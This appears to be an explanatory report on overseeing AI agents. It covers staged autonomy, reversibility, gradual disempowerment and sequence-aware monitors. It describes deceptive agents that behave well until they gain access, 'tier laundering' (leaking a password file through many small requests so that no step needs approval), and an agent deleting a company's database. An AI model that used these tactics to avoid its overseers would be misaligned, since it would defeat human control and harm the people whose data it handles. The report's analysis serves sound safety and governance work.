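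If an agent had hidden aims and could tell which stage it was in, it might behave well until it gained more access. Suppose people think there is a 1 percent chance that their agent is like this. Such an agent and a trustworthy one would both produce a clean record at low stakes, so that record should leave the estimate at 1 percent, whether it covers 100 cases or 100,000. Good conduct is evidence against hidden aims only when an agent with those aims would probably have acted differently. Developers can try to create such situations by making a harmful action look possible and useful to the agent while disabling its effects, but a capable agent may recognize the test.

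An open-ended system may have changed since people gathered the evidence. The 3 percent limit assumes that all 100 cases came from a system with one fixed failure rate. If the agent rewrote its own instructions after the 50th case, the current version has only 50 clean cases, and its upper limit is 5.8 percent. If it rewrites itself every day, as the OpenClaw agent with the nightly job did, a long record may include very few cases from the current version.

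Deliberate improvements can have the same effect. In Doctronic's pilot, physicians judged 31 percent of the AI's refusals to renew a prescription overly cautious. Doctronic co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company could tune the system to approve more. That might spare patients needless delays, but the 91 percent agreement rate applies to the system before any such tuning. The additional approvals would come from cases the earlier version refused, where mistakes may be more likely.

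### Making each step easier to judge

People can make $\delta_k$ easier to estimate by widening one dimension at a time. For example, they might raise the payment limit without adding suppliers. If errors then increase, they know which change to examine first. Utah's pilot partly follows this rule. Between the first two stages, physicians switch from reviewing prescriptions before they are issued to reviewing them afterward, and the number of patients grows, but the treatments stay topical. Fadul hopes eventually to include patients from age 13, and Nolla is exploring birth control. The record of treating acne in adults would be weak evidence for either expansion, especially birth control, which involves different drugs and risks.

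This method takes longer. If a company widens each of four dimensions three times, it needs 12 steps instead of three, or 96 weeks instead of 24 if each step takes eight weeks. The method also can't rule out dangerous combinations. A $500 payment limit may be acceptable with daily review, and a $50 limit with weekly review, but a $500 limit with weekly review could give a thief a week to collect large payments. So after each change, people have to reconsider the permissions they granted earlier.

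They can also restart the count after a major change. Showing that the failure rate is below 1 percent takes 299 clean cases, or six days for an agent with 50 reviewed actions a day. If the agent changes substantially every five days and the count restarts each time, it will never qualify. Developers can avoid this by continuing the search in a sandbox and releasing a frozen copy. The copy can build up a record, but users lose a system that adapts while they use it, which may be why they wanted an open-ended one.

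Someone must also decide which changes are major, since a small edit to a prompt may matter more than a new version of the app. In Utah, all parties must sign any amendment to Nolla's written proposal, so the company can't expand the pilot on its own. Officials still have to judge how much of the old evidence applies after an amendment.

Writing down in advance when autonomy will be withdrawn helps because people disagree about how serious failures are. Waymo called its freeway episodes "largely isolated incidents", while the DMV described them as recurring. They would have had less to argue about under a rule that, for example, ended driverless freeway service after two entries into closed work zones within 90 days. The rule also needs to name someone who can enforce it, as the DMV could through Waymo's permit. A company that supervises its own agent may be able to stop it but unwilling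 to lose the revenue.

Strict conditions will sometimes hold back good systems. If a treatment causes a serious adverse event in one patient in 1,000, there is a 39 percent chance of at least one among 500 patients, and Nolla's target is zero. Such a mistake does less harm if the pilot goes back one stage instead of ending, because people can investigate while patients continue to receive treatment under closer supervision.

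Returning to an earlier stage also gets harder as a program grows. At 10,000 prescriptions a month, Nolla's third stage would require physicians to check a sample of 1,000, plus the cases with side effects or referrals. Going back to the first stage, where two physicians approve each prescription, would require 20,000 reviews a month. Unless the company kept enough physicians available to do them, it would have to turn patients away, and some of those patients might by then have no other dermatologist.

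## Reversible steps that add up to an irreversible change

As Utah's acne program grows, returning it to closer supervision becomes harder, although no single prescription makes the difference. People who test one action at a time can therefore approve every step toward a change they can't undo.

By the strict definition of reversibility, this should be impossible. If each action $a_i$ has an exact inverse, performing the inverses in reverse order restores the starting point:

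$$a_1^{-1}\circ\cdots\circ a_n^{-1}\circ a_n\circ\cdots\circ a_1=\mathrm{id}.$$

In practice, people call an action reversible on weaker grounds. They assume that effects that seem unimportant can be ignored, that a small chance of failure is acceptable, that a repair will be made while it still works, and that whoever makes it can reach everything that changed. Over a long sequence of actions, any of these assumptions can fail.

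| Mechanism | Example | Why each step passes | Why people can't undo the whole |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combination | An agent reads a secret file, then sends 25 short messages | Reading changes nothing, and each message looks harmless | An outsider has the contents of the file |
| Many small risks | An agent takes 1,000 actions | Each has only a 0.1 percent chance of lasting harm | At least one probably does lasting harm |
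| Growing dependence | A hospital hands over its scheduling one clinic at a time | Staff can take back the latest clinic | Most of the staff who did the work have left |
| Copying | Hundreds of companies copy a flawed program | Each company can delete its own copy | Nobody can find all the copies |

Laws don't always specify whether to judge each step or the combined outcome. Tech Policy Press' *When AI Agents Fail, People Ask the Wrong Question About Why* notes that Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires effective human oversight of high-risk systems but doesn't specify the level at which that oversight must operate.

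### Steps that combine into a new effect

Bahidika's four oversight tiers apply to single actions, which leaves a loophole Bahidika calls tier laundering. For example, an agent can read a file of passwords, which normally needs no approval, and then send the whole file out in fragments through 25 small web requests. Each request falls into one of the two lowest tiers, so the agent never reaches the tier where a person must approve.

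The steps can also belong to different agents. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) describes a financial firm that must keep its advisers and traders from sharing certain information. An advisory agent reads about a pending deal, then delegates a task to a trading agent, whose answer contains related information. Each agent stays within its permissions, so a check on either one alone would miss that the advisory agent now holds information from both the advisory and trading sides.

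Bahidika's pilot study doesn't show how often such combinations cause harm, because each incident received one pair of labels, for autonomy and harm, however many actions led to it. The public record may not contain enough detail to do better. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, note that public data about incidents leave out sensitive material such as an agent's reasoning and browser history. The pilot study started with 1,449 incidents in an April 2026 copy of the AI Incident Database. Of these, 214 had agreed labels under the newer of two classification schemes, and 177 of those had usable labels for both autonomy and harm. Bahidika converted each pair of labels into a tier, which put 121 incidents in T1, nine in T2, six in T3 and 41 in T4.

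The tier assignments are also uncertain. Bahidika compared the database's three annotators in pairs and found that their agreement on the tier ranged from 0.58 to 0.77, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The scoring rule puts every severe harm in T4, but the analysis of what the framework would have prevented puts the 15 severe cases with low autonomy in T2. Bahidika acknowledges that one person did the analysis without a separate sample for checking the rule, and that the harm categories are coarse. The analysis also assumed perfect enforcement, which tier laundering would undermine.

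### Many small risks

Small risks add up over many actions. If an agent takes 1,000 independent actions, each with a 0.1 percent chance of causing lasting harm, the chance that at least one does is $1-0.999^{1000}$, or about 63 percent.

A busy agent might take 1,000 actions in a day. If an assessor accepts a 0.1 percent risk of lasting harm for each action without asking how many will follow, the agent will probably cause lasting harm within 1,000 actions. To keep the chance of any lasting harm at 1 percent over that many actions, the risk of each would have to be about 1 in 100,000.

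The calculation assumes that one mistake doesn't make another more likely. That is doubtful for copies of one model, which can fail together. In the extreme case, either all 1,000 actions go wrong or none do.

| | Independent errors | Completely shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of lasting harms | 1 | 1 |
| Chance of at least one | 63 percent | 0.1 percent |
| Chance of ten or more | About 1 in 9 million | 0.1 percent |

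Shared errors make accidents rarer but much larger, which can make full repair impossible. Suppose a technician can restore 20 damaged records before the backups expire. That is enough if the errors are independent and few records fail at once. If 1,000 records fail together, 980 are lost, even though the technician could have restored any one of them.

Real systems probably fall between the two columns. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) credits Kleinberg and Raghavan with the formal argument that institutions using the same model make perfectly correlated errors. But copies that receive different inputs will often make different mistakes. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) warns that models from different developers can still share training data and methods, and therefore share blind spots. Buying from several suppliers may help less than a company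 expects. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026), a study of AI agents in financial markets, found that errors were more correlated between two highly capable models from different companies than between two weaker models from the same company.

### Growing dependence on a result

Collingridge's dilemma of 1980 is that people can easily change a technology only before they know its effects. The difficulty comes partly from accumulation. Croy explains that technologies come to depend on one another, so changing one means changing many others. *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, by Genus and Stirling, describes Collingridge's example of electricity planning. Planners expect demand to grow and build extra power stations just in case. Consumers get used to the plentiful supply and use more, so the forecast seems correct and the planners build again. Collingridge found that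 technologies are especially hard to correct when they take a long time to build, come in large units, and need a lot of capital and specialized infrastructure.

An AI system can become entrenched through steps that are each reversible. Suppose a hospital has 12 clinics and 12 schedulers. Each month an AI system takes over scheduling for one clinic and one scheduler leaves. After nine months, three schedulers remain. Taking back the latest clinic would give each of them a third more work, which they could manage for a while, but taking back all nine would quadruple their work. Reviewers could truthfully conclude every month that the latest change was reversible, because they compared the hospital with how it was a month earlier instead of with its original state.

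*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar argument about whole societies. People influence economies and governments deliberately, by voting and by choosing what to buy. They also have influence because companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. Suppose organizations replace people with AI one job at a time, each to keep up with its competitors. Any one replacement may be easy to reverse. But as replacements accumulate, people lose the wages, the tax contributions and the ability to strike that gave them the power to demand a reversal.

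Kulveit and colleagues compare a government that no longer depends on its citizens' taxes to states that live on oil revenue, which have less reason to listen to their citizens. Attempts to help can add to the problem. If such a government supports everyone who has lost a job, those people also come to depend on it. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that people could suffer an "effectively irreversible" loss of influence even if every AI system did what its owner asked.

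Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, replies that this account includes feedback that speeds up the loss but none that counteracts it. People organize when a technology threatens them. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and the Writers Guild of America has bargained for protection against AI. Workers displaced by AI are often highly skilled, which may help them organize. Laws and institutions also differ between countries, so AI may spread at different speeds, and some changes may be reversed.

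This is a good reason to doubt that the decline would be smooth or happen everywhere, but a weaker reason to think people could stop it. Jedlička concedes that the direct effects of machine-breaking were often short-lived, and expects that people whose livelihoods depend on AI may defend it. Kulveit and colleagues do consider revolt, and argue that a state with AI surveillance and security forces might suppress it. Strikes work only while employers need the strikers. Neither side measures how quickly people are losing influence, so the argument shows how reversible choices could become permanent but not how likely this is.

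### Effects that spread through copying

A company that copies a program can usually delete its copy in seconds, so the copying is reversible for that company. But the program's author can't delete copies on other people's computers. Suppose 500 companies copy a program with a hidden flaw, and the author has a 99 percent chance of getting each one to remove it. The chance of removing every copy is $0.99^{500}$, or less than 1 percent, and on average five copies remain. If other people can copy the program from any remaining copy, it can spread again.

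Changes can move a flaw and also alter its form. Jedlička describes early decisions about training data and model behavior as "foundational imprints" that developers may carry over into later systems. If a developer trains a new model on the outputs of a flawed one, deleting the old model doesn't correct the new one. For an open-ended system, this is easiest to prevent before a result leaves containment, when there may be only one copy.

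### Limiting the total change

Four remedies address some of these mechanisms, but each has a cost and leaves at least one largely untouched.

| Remedy | Main cost | What it leaves largely untouched |
|---|---|---|
| Judge whole sequences | A shared history of every agent's actions, and false alarms | Growing dependence, which often leaves no trace in that history |
| Set a budget for total change | Useful work stops when the budget runs out | Harmful combinations small enough to fit the budget |
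| Keep the replaced system working | Paying for two systems | Combinations that leak information, and copying |
| Rehearse the reversal | Staff time and interrupted service | Combinations that leak information, and copies held by outsiders |

Bahidika proposes software that counts the sensitive reads, changes and outside contacts among an agent's recent actions. If a count gets too high, or the sequence matches a known pattern, the next action needs more oversight. Nobody has tested this detector, and an open-ended system might produce a pattern that isn't on its list. When several agents are involved, the software needs their combined history. *OpenAgentFlow* (2026) recommends keeping that history outside the agents and basing it on what the controlling software observes rather than on the agents' own reports.

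In *SafetyDrift*, Dhodapkar and Pishori (2026) tested a monitor that takes earlier steps into account. They collected 357 simulated runs of an agent doing office and technical tasks. The monitor tracks the most sensitive data the agent has read, the most powerful tool it has used, and whether its actions are reversible. It uses earlier runs of the same type of task to estimate the chance of a violation within the next few steps.

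| Method | Violations caught, out of 38 | False alarms in 34 safe runs |
|---|---|---|
| AI judge that sees one step | 20 | 13 |
| AI judge that also sees the last three steps | 22 | 16 |
| Monitor with a running history | 36 | 4 |

The comparison is biased toward the monitor, because Dhodapkar and Pishori used much the same rules to label violations as to run it. The rules mostly check which tools an agent used and don't examine the content of its emails. If an agent removed all private data from a summary before emailing it, the rules could still count the email as a leak, and a judge that correctly allowed it would be scored as wrong. All 100 runs of research and communication tasks counted as violations, so the monitor had little left to predict on those tasks.

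Stopping a sequence at the right moment is also difficult. *PASTABench* (Sun, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 models on 1,139 artificial sequences, each marked with the first sign of danger and the point at which harm would become irreversible. GPT-4o did best, stopping between the two points and correctly identifying the risk in 41 percent of cases. It had drafted the labels for those points, which may have given it an advantage. On average, the models stopped too early in 47 percent of cases and too late in less than 1 percent. Most of them are well behind today's leading models, but a monitor that stopped too early this often would interrupt a great deal of harmless work.

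**Budgets for total change.** An action budget pauses an agent after it has spent a set amount of money or made a set number of changes, until someone renews its permission. Kaptein and colleagues propose a single budget shared by all of an organization's agents. Software estimates the probability that each task will end in a violation, and the sum of these probabilities must stay within a limit $B$. If each task has a 0.1 percent chance and $B=0.1$, the agents can have 100 tasks under way. This budget limits the average number of violations, but it does not rule out many at once, because the sum is the same whether the errors are independent or shared.

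For growing dependence, the budget has to measure change from a fixed starting point. The hospital could stop handing over clinics once its remaining schedulers could no longer take them all back within a week. Budgets work less well against combinations of steps, because even one email can carry a password. People may also be tempted to raise the limit. Kulveit and colleagues expect restrictions on AI's influence to be mostly stopgaps, since people gain more by evading a restriction when it makes them give up more value.

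Collingridge advised people to keep several technical options available, even if this meant losing economies of scale. If each scheduler costs the hospital $60,000 a year, replacing all 12 saves $720,000. Keeping four so that the old system still works would reduce that saving by $240,000, and they would need to schedule real clinics or their skills would fade. A competing hospital that kept none would have lower costs. Keeping the schedulers also wouldn't help with a leaked patient file or a flawed program that others had copied.

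A backup that nobody has tried to restore may not work. After an agent deleted PocketOS's database, the company recovered the data days later only because its cloud provider delayed deletions, according to *The Agent Accountability Stack* (Pan, 2026). *9 seconds*, by the newsletter writer mhsu2112, reports that a separate backup could be about 90 days out of date. Practicing a restoration from that backup could have revealed the missing months before the accident.

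The hospital could likewise run its clinics without the AI for one day each quarter. Patients would wait longer that day, but managers would learn about lost skills while they could still train replacements. One day would not show whether staff could manage without the AI for a month. Rehearsing a reversal of the changes that Kulveit and colleagues fear is harder still. A tax office can practice working without its AI for a week, but this wouldn't show whether citizens still had enough influence to make the government give up the AI.
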